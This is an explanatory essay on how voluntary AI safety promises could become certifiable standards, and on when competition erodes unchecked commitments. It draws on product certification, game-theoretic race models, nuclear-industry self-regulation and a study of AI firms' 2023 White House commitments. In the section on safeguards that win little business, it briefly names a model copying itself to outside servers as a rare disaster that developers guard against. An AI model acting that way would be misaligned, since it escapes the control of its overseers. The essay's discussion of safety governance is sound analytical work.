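# Turning voluntary AI standards into certifiable requirements, and when market self-regulation fails

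## Standards, audits and certificates: how the system works

A technical standard is a document that sets out shared rules or characteristics for products, ways of working or organisations. Laboratories, inspectors and auditors are paid to check whether firms meet standards, and other bodies oversee the checkers. Most people see this system only as a small mark printed on an appliance.

AI developers have made many safety promises that nobody outside their companies checks. Firms in other industries have made similar promises, and in some of those industries the promises became standards and then certificates that outsiders can rely on. Understanding how that happens, and why it sometimes doesn't, requires some terms that specialists use more strictly than most people do.

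A pledge is a firm's public promise about its own conduct. It is usually less detailed than a standard, and the firm can reword it at any time. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make pledges in their safety frameworks, which state what dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. A voluntary standard is a published set of practices or specifications that no law obliges a firm to follow. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* distinguishes standards from "technical regulations" only by whether compliance is mandatory, so the two can have identical wording. A licence is permission that a public authority gives a particular firm before the firm may act, as with a nuclear power station, and the authority can revoke it.

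### Writing a requirement that someone can check

Before anyone can check a requirement, somebody has to write it in a checkable form. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary of the two main international standards organisations, defines a "specified requirement" broadly, as any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, say requirements should be precise and objectively verifiable, and where possible should describe how a product performs rather than how it is made. In their example, a standard for water pipes might set the pressure a pipe must withstand and the test for it. If the standard instead required copper of a given gauge and diameter, a stainless steel pipe could not comply, even if it withstood the pressure.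 They also warn that a standard must cover enough of the product to achieve its aim. A standard for a coffee pot's cord alone would not make the pot electrically safe, because the heating element can also kill.

A verifiable requirement is worded so that an outsider can use specified evidence to decide whether the firm meets it. Recent US rules on small round "button" batteries show how much work this wording takes. These batteries can burn through a child's throat in as little as two hours. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator for household goods, knew of 27 deaths and an estimated 54,300 emergency-room injuries from swallowed or inserted batteries between 2011 and 2021, according to its *Making Families Safer from Button Cell or Coin Battery Dangers* (2023). Reese's Law, enacted in August 2022, requires a product to hold its battery in a way that eliminates or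 "adequately reduces" the risk that a child of six or younger swallows it during foreseeable use or misuse.

Laboratories cannot test a requirement as vague as "adequately". CPSC's *Safety Standard for Button Cell or Coin Batteries and Consumer Products* (2023) describes how the commission's staff compared the existing voluntary standards, including UL 4200A. In February 2023 the commission provisionally found that none of them was good enough. Some locks that were supposed to need two separate movements could be opened with one finger. Drop tests missed parts of the casing that a child might press, so the commission wanted a compression test, borrowed from the toy standard. It also wanted ten drops for every product, whatever its weight, and twisting and pulling tests, because children wrench at things and use their teeth.

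The publisher of UL 4200A revised the standard substantially and approved the new version on 30 August 2023. Nine days later the commission voted 4–0 to make it mandatory. A battery compartment must now either need a tool, such as a screwdriver or a coin, or need at least two independent and simultaneous movements by hand, and the product must pass a series of tests that imitate use and misuse. A stranger with a sample and a test bench can decide whether it passes. (Whether fewer children now swallow batteries is a separate matter, and the injury figures above all predate the rule.)

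Many AI promises are hard to check because they concern what a company will do later. ISO/IEC use "verification" for checking claims about past events or results already obtained. For claims about future use, they use "validation", a weaker check that confirms only that the claim is plausible. An outsider can verify that a developer ran a stated test before releasing a model. A developer may also promise to stop training if a certain danger appears. Until it does, an outsider can judge only whether that promise is plausible.

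### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a requirement is met. In first-party assessment, or self-declaration, the firm itself states that it meets the requirement. In second-party assessment, a customer does the checking, as when a car maker sends inspectors to a supplier's plant. ISO/IEC also count regulators as second parties, since they act for the people who use the product. In third-party certification, an independent body assesses a product, process or organisation and states in writing that it meets a standard.

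An audit examines evidence against stated criteria. It does not always lead to a certificate, and a firm that announces an audit has not necessarily passed it.

Press releases tend to blur the definitions of "first-party" and "independent". If a firm hires a consultant to audit it and controls the consultant's work, the audit is still first-party, however distinguished the consultant. Independence means freedom from another organisation's control or authority, so a checker can still count as independent when the firm it examines pays its fee, which is the usual arrangement in product certification.

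Self-declaration is sometimes adequate. Carnahan and Phelps note that regulators and buyers generally accept it where a failure would do little harm, where the law punishes firms for selling noncompliant goods, or where bad goods can be removed from the market. These tests are useful for AI too. Published model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, fail the third test because the developer cannot recall them.

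### A toaster oven's way to its mark

Suppose an office buys a toaster oven. The requirements for the oven come from a standard writer, UL Standards & Engagement, a US nonprofit that has developed nearly 1,700 standards and guidance documents since 1903. Its standard for such appliances, UL 1026, requires toaster ovens to have protection against overheating and pressure cookers to withstand five times their maximum design pressure, according to UL's summary, *Household Electric Cooking and Food Serving Appliances*.

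Next, the oven's maker asks one or more testing laboratories for a quotation and picks one to certify the product. *Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010), from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, describes the fixed order of the laboratory's work. The laboratory first tests a sample or prototype against the standard. If the sample passes, inspectors visit the factory to check that the production line will make the same product. The laboratory then issues its certificate and allows the maker to put the laboratory's registered mark on every unit. Its inspectors return periodically to confirm that the ovens leaving the factory are still identical to the one tested. A later repair or modification that changes the design voids the approval, which is awkward for any product that its maker keeps updating.

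Accreditation is the checking and approval of certification bodies themselves. OSHA accredits the laboratories that certify workplace equipment, and its *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants* describes the process ("NRTL" stands for nationally recognised testing laboratory). Staff review the laboratory's application and generally visit its premises. OSHA then publishes a preliminary finding, takes comments for 30 days and makes a decision. It audits the laboratories regularly, and each must apply for renewal every five years. A laboratory must be completely independent of the makers and sellers of the products it certifies, and of the employers who use them. OSHA does not write the product standards or rank the laboratories, and it treats all those recognised for a given standard as equally capable. A maker can therefore choose the cheapest or quickest laboratory recognised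 for that standard without any disadvantage with OSHA.

Elsewhere, a specialised accreditation body usually does OSHA's job. An international association, Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026), sits above these bodies. It took over the work of two older associations on 1 January 2026 and runs the arrangement under which accreditation bodies recognise each other's results. There is no higher level of oversight. Accreditation bodies themselves declare that they meet the standard for such bodies, as Carnahan and Phelps point out, and staff from similar bodies assess them.

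The legal duty falls on the office. OSHA has authority only over employers, so it cannot order the oven's maker to certify anything. Its inspectors look for the mark when they visit a workplace, and it can penalise an employer who uses unapproved equipment. Makers seek certificates because their customers need them. The European CE mark is not a substitute, since it indicates that the manufacturer has declared the product compliant. Marks are not always reliable, and OSHA warns of counterfeits and of genuine marks from laboratories that it never recognised for that type of product.

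### What a certificate does and does not attest

The oven has a product certificate, which attests that a sample met a stated standard and that the factory was still making the same product when inspectors last checked. The certificate covers only the hazards in the standard.

Some standards cover the process of making a product. An organic certificate, for example, attests to how a farmer grew a carrot, but not to whether it is more nutritious than other carrots. Process certificates are useful when people can't tell from the finished product how it was made.

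A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, but sets no performance level for its products. The best known is ISO 9001, on quality management. To certify a firm, auditors compare its written policies and procedures with the standard, then check whether the firm carries them out. The certification covers a defined scope, which may be narrower than the whole company. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and the IAF, the accreditation bodies' association at the time, says the certificate should give confidence that the firm works out what its customers and the law require, monitors its products and traces the causes of defects. The certificate does not imply that the product is superior, or that anyone has certified the product itself. The two bodies' parallel statement on food safety, *Expected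 Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000*, adds that a certified firm may still have to recall its food.

If a toaster factory has an ISO 9001 certificate but its toasters carry no safety mark, a buyer knows something about how the factory is run but very little about whether a toaster will catch fire. The same limit applies to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard under which AI companies can now obtain certificates, because it is also a management-system standard.

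In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a working group of academics, companies and auditors observed that draft AI standards dealt mostly with how a company makes and carries out decisions, and gave no clear direction on whether those decisions should serve safety, efficiency or profit. The group thought governments would have to settle that, because standards committees have no mandate to. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that certifiers should verify how AI systems affect people in actual use, because evidence about process does not reveal outcomes. This seems right for everyday harms, such as a hiring tool that rejects good candidates. It helps much less with a catastrophe that has not happened yet, because there is no outcome to measure and a clean record is weak evidence that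 a rare event won't happen. Certifiers would then have to rely on tests and on evidence about process.

Certificates of every kind also become less reliable over time. Repeated checks, called surveillance, keep a certificate meaningful, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw it. ISO/IEC note that a certificate is not by itself a legal guarantee.

### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

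A firm may be free in law to ignore a standard and still have no real choice. There are four main routes from voluntary to compulsory:

- Buyers can write the standard into purchase contracts. Some buyers, public and private, let a supplier tender only if it holds an ISO 9001 certificate.
- Insurers can insist on it. UL itself began in 1894 as a bureau of the National Board of Fire Underwriters, according to Wikipedia's *UL (safety organization)*, and insurers still often demand its certificates.
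- A legislature or regulator can cite the standard in law, as happened with UL 4200A under Reese's Law.
- A government can make proof of conformity a condition of market access. In the United States a radio transmitter needs a certificate from a private body that the Federal Communications Commission has approved.

The routes can combine. The toaster oven's maker has no legal duty, but the employer does, and the employer's purchasing in turn binds the maker. Liability also pushes makers to comply. Compliance Gate's *Kitchen Appliance Regulations in the United States*, a guide for importers, describes compliance with UL standards as voluntary but required in practice, partly because makers and importers are liable for what they sell.

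Making certification compulsory also helps create the laboratories and auditors needed to do it. They have to buy equipment and train people before they can certify anything, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute group found that they won't do so without some sign of demand. Even for battery compartments, testing capacity was short, and CPSC gave firms 180 days of leniency because of this. AI has many more unsettled test methods than battery compartments do, so if a legislature made certification compulsory tomorrow, there might be few people competent to certify.

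All four routes start from a requirement that somebody can check, but AI developers' safety promises are mostly not written that way. Can anyone rewrite them so that an outsider could verify and certify them? Until someone does, when does competition lead firms to break or weaken their promises?

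## Why unchecked promises give way under competition, and when they hold

The argument that competition wears down unchecked promises runs in four steps:

1. Safeguards cost a firm money or time.
2. Buyers cannot see whether the safeguards are in place.
3. Much of the harm from a missing safeguard falls on people who are neither the firm nor its customers.
4. A firm that skips its safeguards therefore gains on a rival that keeps them, and the rival has a reason to follow.

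Economists applied this reasoning to shoddy goods and polluting factories long before Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied it to AI developers in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, while all three worked at OpenAI. They assume that companies care only about profit. They don't find this plausible, but it lets them examine something like a worst case. Most people at AI companies presumably do care whether their products hurt anyone, but competition may keep a company from acting on that concern when its rivals don't.

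### How well each step holds up

Safeguards require a developer to pay for testing and research, and a test that delays a release by a month gives rivals an extra month to compete. Safeguards can also rule out a product altogether or make it worse, as when a car company limits the speed of its self-driving cars.

But many safeguards improve the product. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that chatbots that make things up put customers off, so a developer that fixed the problem would win business. (Trout works for a company that insures AI.) In some of the economic models Trout reviews, firms with similar products compete so hard on safety that they overspend on it. Safeguards against rare disasters, however, win little business, because a customer who picks the developer with better defences against, say, a model copying itself to outside servers will probably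 never notice any benefit.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses used cars to show how hidden quality can prevent trade. Suppose owners know what their cars are worth to them, and these values are spread evenly between nothing and $2,000. Buyers can't tell the cars apart, but would value any given car at one and a half times what its owner does, so every car ought to change hands. At a price of $1,000, only owners of cars worth less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, who therefore won't pay $1,000. A lower price drives out more of the good cars, and buyers again value the remaining cars at less than the price, so no car sells at any price.

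Buyers who can't tell a careful AI developer from a careless one will pay both the same, so the careful one can't recover its costs. Askell and colleagues add that developers themselves may not know how safe a model is, because neural networks are hard to interpret and their failures are hard to predict.

A good objection to this is that sellers will reveal the quality of their goods voluntarily if they can prove it cheaply and buyers trust the proof. The owner of the best car will do so first. The owner of the second-best car must then do the same or be lumped in with the rest, and so on down until only the worst sellers stay silent. Lecture notes from MIT call this the "full disclosure principle" and describe it as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's result. By this reasoning, careful developers should publish their proof, and buyers should suspect the ones that don't. But a press release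 isn't proof that buyers can trust. Akerlof's own paper discusses institutions that counteract the problem of hidden quality, such as guarantees and brand names, and third-party certification does the same.

The easiest step in the argument to accept is that AI can harm people who neither make nor buy it. When a court buys a biased tool for predicting which defendants will reoffend, the defendants suffer from the bias and the court does not. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. The experts held developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies most responsible for dealing with the risks, and thought users and the general public were most exposed to them. They also rated competition between developers or states as one of the most severe risks, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophic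 harm within five years if nobody adds further safeguards. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These ratings are averages of opinion, and there is no track record to compare them with. A disaster on that scale would also hurt the developer and its customers, but the developer would bear only a small part of the loss. A developer interested only in profit would consider only that part when deciding how much to spend on safeguards.

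The evidence on whether competition makes firms less careful in practice is mixed. Trout cites one study that found more investment in pollution control in industries with fewer competitors, and a later one that contradicted it. The evidence on financial strain is clearer. Firms with thin margins, including airlines, tend to have less safe products or more injured workers. The conclusion therefore depends on the size of the costs and gains, as a small example shows.

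### Two firms and one promise

Suppose two firms sell similar products and have both promised to keep a certain safeguard. Each would earn 10 before the effects below (the numbers are made up, and the unit could be millions of dollars a year). Keeping the safeguard costs a firm s = 3. A firm that skips it while its rival keeps it takes g = 2 of business from the rival, because it can release sooner or charge less. Each firm that skips it also reduces both firms' earnings by h = 2.5, because the public trusts the whole industry less.

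| | Rival keeps the promise | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps the promise** | 7 each | firm 2.5, rival 9.5 |
| **Firm skips** | firm 9.5, rival 2.5 | 5 each |

If both keep the promise, each pays 3 for the safeguard and earns 10 − 3 = 7. If only one skips the safeguard, it takes 2 in business from its rival but loses 2.5 from reduced trust, so it earns 10 + 2 − 2.5 = 9.5. The rival pays for the safeguard and loses both business and trust, so it earns 10 − 3 − 2 − 2.5 = 2.5. If both skip it, neither takes business from the other, but each suffers the loss of trust twice and earns 10 − 2.5 − 2.5 = 5.

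If its rival doesn't skip, a firm earns 9.5 by skipping instead of 7. If its rival does skip, it earns 5 instead of 2.5. The gain is s + g − h = 2.5 in both cases, so both firms skip and earn 5, although both would prefer to earn 7.

The trap exists only when h is between 1.5 and 5. Above 5, a lapse would hurt the skipper so much that neither firm would skip. Below 1.5, both firms would be better off when both skipped, and only the public would lose. That may be the more worrying case, because the industry would then have no selfish reason to want a scheme.

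In the example, trust between the firms doesn't help until the payoffs change, because a firm that is certain its rival will cooperate still does better by skipping. Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is confidence that the other side will cooperate. The other four concern payoffs: what firms gain when all cooperate, what a firm loses by cooperating alone, what it gains by cheating alone, and what everyone loses when all cheat.

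Adding more firms increases each firm's incentive to skip. Suppose a lapse costs the industry 5 in total, however many firms share the loss. If the number of firms rises from two to ten, each firm's share of the loss falls from 2.5 to 0.5, and its gain from skipping rises from 2.5 to 4.5. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) describes the same effect in general terms.

Firms usually compete for years, though, and repetition can make the promise hold. Suppose each firm keeps its safeguard until it catches the other skipping, then skips for ever. A cheat gains 2.5 at once but, after being caught, earns 5 a year instead of 7. If the rival always notices, keeping the promise pays for any firm that values a dollar next year at 56 cents or more today. If the rival notices only one lapse in ten, because it can't tell a lapse from an ordinary bad year, the figure rises to 93 cents. A startup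 that may not exist next year is unlikely to be so patient. If one developer could gain a permanent lead, as Askell and colleagues note some people expect, its rivals would have few later chances to punish it.

### Adding a checker

Now suppose that somebody checks. The checker catches a firm that skips with probability p. The firm then pays a penalty F and loses v in custom, on top of the general loss of trust. A firm that cares only about profit will keep its promise when the expected loss is larger than the gain from skipping:

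p(F + v) > s + g − h

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 2.5.

Deterrence requires both a chance of detection and a consequence for being caught. If the checker catches every lapse but nothing follows, F and v are both zero, so the left-hand side is zero and firms skip. If the law sets a penalty of 1,000 but nobody checks, p is zero, so the left-hand side is again zero and firms still skip.

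Between these extremes, checking and penalties can partly replace each other. If F and v add up to 5, the checker must catch more than half of all lapses. If it catches only one in ten, their sum must exceed 25. But a firm with only 10 to lose goes bankrupt before it loses 25, so no penalty is large enough to deter it unless the checker catches more than one lapse in four.

### When the prize is for coming first

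In the example, anyone who skips alone gains a modest 2. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme contest, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and only the winner's precautions matter.

Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

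Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and beating a rival is worth the safety level times e. Against this, the team has made a disaster slightly likelier in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss balance, which happens at:

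safety level = μ / (e × n), or 1 if that is smaller

Two bitter rivals (e = 1) with μ = 1 choose a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, it ends in disaster 80% of the time. If the two rivals dislike each other only half as much, neither cuts safety. A higher μ also helps, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety.

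Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about each other's capability. For two bitter rivals with μ = 2, the formulas give no risk when neither team knows its own or the other's capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both. A leader who can see that the runner-up is close behind cuts safety to stay in front. Publishing a league table of models' capabilities could therefore speed up a race. This result doesn't cover checks on safeguards, because the model doesn't include them. It also leaves out laws and contracts.

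The model also assumes a single finishing line, but Askell and colleagues think AI development may be a race without an end. Being first may also be worth less than it seems. They note that latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to settle, and that some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Even so, a moderate advantage from being ahead would keep up the pressure, especially between close rivals.

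The firms' behaviour depends less on whether the prize exists than on whether their leaders believe in it. Trout observes that the heads of the leading AI companies describe the race in existential terms, and that in March 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its previous year's revenue. If g in the two-firm example were 12, the expected loss needed to deter skipping would be 12.5, more than the firm's total earnings.

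### The conditions for failure

Unchecked promises are most likely to fail under these conditions:

- **Hidden quality.** Nobody notices a lapse, so p is low and customers stay.
- **Harm to third parties.** Neither the firm nor its customers pay for most of the damage.
- **Losses beyond what the firm can pay.** Bankruptcy puts a ceiling on F.
- **A large prize for being first.** This raises g.
- **Rare and delayed accidents.** A careless firm can go for years without any sign of trouble, and the managers responsible may have left by the time it comes.
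- **Rivals outside the scheme.** They can take business from members without risking the scheme's penalties.
- **No credible threat of law.** A firm that dislikes the scheme's penalties can simply leave.

Frontier AI meets several of these conditions fairly clearly. The one about bankruptcy is arguable. Trout asked whether AI companies could pay damages of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. On figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay easily. Many of the startups would have gone bankrupt, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on their investors putting in more money. (Finances in this industry change quickly, so the startups' position may be quite different now.)

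Trout expected companies' inability to pay for damages to be the main problem, but concluded that it wasn't. Trout thinks the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much the same if they had to keep $20 billion in cash, and considers the race for market share at least as serious a problem. A startup that is burning through its money has more reason to fear falling behind than to fear a lawsuit over an unlikely accident, so the threat of bankruptcy can make it either more or less careful. This argument is persuasive for an accident that costs $20 billion, but Trout chose that figure because insurers could cover it. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues worry about much larger catastrophes, and no company could pay for one that killed a million people.

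### The case for market discipline

Drug makers sell products whose quality is hard to observe, run expensive trials and stand to gain a lot from being first, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers have together made failures expensive enough to deter it. A defender of markets can fairly object that the two-firm example starts by assuming all three are absent.

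Customers alone can be enough to make firms keep their promises if they can see the safeguard. Suppose buyers notice often enough that a firm that skips the safeguard while its rival keeps it can expect to lose 3 in business to that rival. The firm that skips now earns 6.5, less than the 7 it would earn by keeping its promise. The rival earns 5.5, more than the 5 it would earn by skipping too. Each firm therefore earns more by keeping its promise, whatever the other does. Large buyers such as banks and hospital groups are well placed to create this incentive because they can demand test results and write penalties into contracts. They will mostly protect themselves, though, and a bank has little reason to pay extra to protect strangers from a model it uses for paperwork.

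A firm's reputation works in much the same way when accidents are frequent enough for buyers to learn from them. Trout's review finds that reputation can make up for missing information about safety, but does so less well as competition increases. Buyers may also judge the industry as a whole, in which case a careless firm benefits from the reputation of careful ones.

*The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), by the political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski, offers a theory of how firms get round this. It treats a voluntary programme as a club whose members do more than the law requires. Everyone benefits from the cleaner air, but members also share a good reputation that the club can withhold from outsiders. That reputation is worth having only if members deserve it, so the club must stop them from taking credit without doing the work. It can do so with outside audits, publication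 of the results and sanctions, and Prakash and Potoski consider programmes with all three the strongest. In the terms of the example, a club can turn part of h, the loss that a careless firm spreads over everyone, into v, a loss that the firm bears itself, but only if buyers care who belongs.

Liability addresses harms that customers ignore, because a court can make a firm compensate people who never bought its product. It works best when the victim can show who caused the damage and the firm can pay for it. Some harms from AI are too diffuse for that. If people come to distrust everything they read online, for example, they will have no obvious firm to sue.

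Insurers can make up for some of these weaknesses. An insurer turns a remote and uncertain loss into a yearly bill, and it can inspect firms, charge careful ones less, or refuse coverage. It also has little reason to care which of its customers outcompetes the others. But insurance makes firms less careful, since the insurer pays for accidents. Insurers have sometimes set their prices too low to win business, or encouraged box-ticking that protected their customers in court without making anyone safer.

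There is also very little insurance for AI catastrophes. Trout is almost certain that existing policies exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout proposes requiring developers to carry insurance that covers only catastrophes, preferably from a specialised mutual insurer that they own together. That could work, but a legislature would have to impose it, so it is hardly market self-regulation.

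### The nuclear operators

The best example of self-regulation comes from American nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the public and regulators turned against the whole industry. Joseph Rees called his 1996 book on what followed *Hostages of Each Other*, because one badly run plant could now ruin every operator.

Nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. INPO collects good practices, gives each operator a report card and relies mostly on peer pressure, but an insurer and a regulator give it stronger backing. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers only INPO members and considers the inspections when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke a plant's licence. According to Trout's summary of Rees, INPO once got a plant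 owner's two top executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the commission.

Trout calls the result unusually effective, and Askell and colleagues report that observers generally rate INPO above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. They suggest that INPO may do better because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose sanctions. American electricity companies in 1979 were also mostly local monopolies, so an operator that saved money on safety could not take another operator's customers. This made g close to zero, while h was enormous. AI developers may well share the nuclear operators' fear of one disaster ruining everyone, but they have much more to gain by cutting corners because they compete for the same customers.

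The nuclear operators behind INPO already had liability insurance before the Three Mile Island accident, and their insurer seems to have made a meaningful effort to monitor them, but the accident still happened. When the plant's owner later sued the manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out, and other operators pressed them to settle out of court. A shared reputation gives firms a reason to hide one another's problems as well as to fix them.

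### The regulator in the background

INPO is a single case, and a regulator backed it throughout. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, looked for the same pattern across many American industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Plants with poor records were significantly less likely to do so, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

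They also found that plants were more likely to keep commitments made without an explicit threat of sanctions, which fits the deterrence formula badly. Firms that sign up under threat may do so for show, or regulators may threaten the firms that were least likely to comply anyway. In *Virtue or Else*, an article on the research, Ruvinsky concludes that monitoring matters more than threats, although large penalties do improve compliance in general. Short suggested to Ruvinsky that activists could do some of the monitoring too.

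Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reported the results of an earlier paper by the same two researchers on a self-policing programme at the US Environmental Protection Agency. On average, plants that joined had fewer of the abnormal events that release toxic pollution. All the strong evidence for this came from plants with clean records, and the researchers found no such improvement among plants with a history of violations. Some of the difference may also reflect which plants chose to join. Regulators inspected plants less after they joined. That is reasonable for a plant with a clean record, but if close monitoring is what makes firms keep their commitments, reducing inspections whenever a firm makes a promise will make the promise less reliable.

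## What AI developers promised and what they did, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the plants that Short and Toffel studied, AI developers had no regulator that could send inspectors when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple joined in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), whose *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the first comprehensive study of what the companies then did.

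### Eight promises to the White House

The companies promised to red-team their models, meaning that staff and outsiders would attack them in search of dangerous behaviour, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and disloyal employees, and to reward outsiders who found security flaws. Finally, they promised to help people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound, report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, study the harm AI might do to society, and use AI to tackle problems such as climate change and cancer.

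The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Congress has passed no such regulations. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but did not change the companies' promises, so they formally remain in effect.

Where a promise in the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. These promises therefore did not apply to a new model that matched GPT-4 without surpassing it. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), closed this gap by comparing each new model with the company's own most advanced one. But it also made the management of each promise "specific to the capabilities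 of each AI system", which gave companies wide discretion over what a promise required of them.

Supporters saw practical value in the promises anyway. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argued that competitive, secretive companies often share the same vulnerabilities and would make faster progress on safety if they exchanged information. Four of the first seven signatories had already set up an industry forum for safety research. Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was more guarded. In comments CNAS (2023) published three days after the announcement, Fist warned that doing something about security on paper is very different from doing enough to reduce the main risks.

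### Scoring the promises

To measure how much the companies had done, Wang and colleagues split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, giving 480 scores. A company got a 1 if the researchers found a public document from the company showing that it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 otherwise. They counted only material the company had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. They read blog posts, technical reports and safety frameworks, and used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for anything they had missed.

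The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, scoring 17% on average. This promise had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The average means that companies met an indicator in about eight of 48 cases, all of them at Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from an AI policy research centre, cited warnings from senior US officials that China might try to steal the leading companies' models.

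A zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unguarded. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, committed companies to publish anything. A company may keep quiet about how it catches disloyal employees because the details would help those employees avoid detection. It may also lack permission to reveal what it has told a government or another company. The search probably missed some information too, since companies bury documents deep in their websites or take them down. The promise also suited several signatories badly, because they mostly don't develop models and may have had few weights to protect.

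A score of 1 isn't proof of good practice either, because it rests on the company's own account, however carefully researchers read it. It also doesn't show that the promise changed anything. The researchers searched for actions since the beginning of 2023, so a company could score for something it did before it signed. Wang and colleagues saw this problem and recommended that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they had done to fulfil it, partly to show whether they had changed course.

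The 53% average measures how much companies could show from their own publications, so the share of promises they kept could be higher or lower. The study is still good evidence that, for about half of the promises, a diligent outsider working from public documents couldn't tell whether the companies had kept them, even though most had signed more than a year earlier.

The wording of the promises was partly to blame. Wang and colleagues took each indicator word for word from the commitments, and one indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. A vague promise is still vague as a yes-or-no question. The researchers had to develop more specific criteria as they went along, and they found that scorers disagreed. They recommend that future commitments state the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it.

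A checkable version of the red-teaming promise, for example, might require a developer to give an outside team four weeks' access to every model above a stated size before release, and to publish the team's report within 30 days after release. These numbers are only illustrative. An outsider could check compliance from the contract, an access log, and the dates of release and publication. The outside team might still do poor work, so someone would also have to set requirements for it.

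### Seoul and the safety frameworks

The next round of promises concerned dangers that had not yet appeared. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish protocols for testing their models for severe risks and reducing those risks. Four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of such protocols, counted 12 companies that had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The earliest dated from September 2023, before the summit.

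The Seoul commitments improved on those of 2023 in the narrow sense that anyone can check whether a framework exists. The companies also made the much more demanding promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. But each company would set its own thresholds, run its own tests and decide whether its safeguards were good enough.

### Promises that depend on rivals

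Two developers have since revised their frameworks to account for what competitors do. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

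One can defend this clause because, in the two-firm example, the threat of retaliation could keep both firms careful. OpenAI's clause is milder than that threat, since the company would stay somewhat more careful than its rival. The clause is also more candid than a flat promise that everyone suspects the company would weaken under pressure.

The example has only two firms, but the real industry has many. The least careful developer able to build a dangerous system could lower the standard for every company with a clause like this to just above its own. OpenAI would also have to judge its rival's safeguards, which are mostly hidden from outsiders, and a developer could weaken its protections in response to a lapse that never happened. Outside certification would be useful even to companies with no interest in reassuring the public, because they could learn from it what their competitors were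 actually doing.

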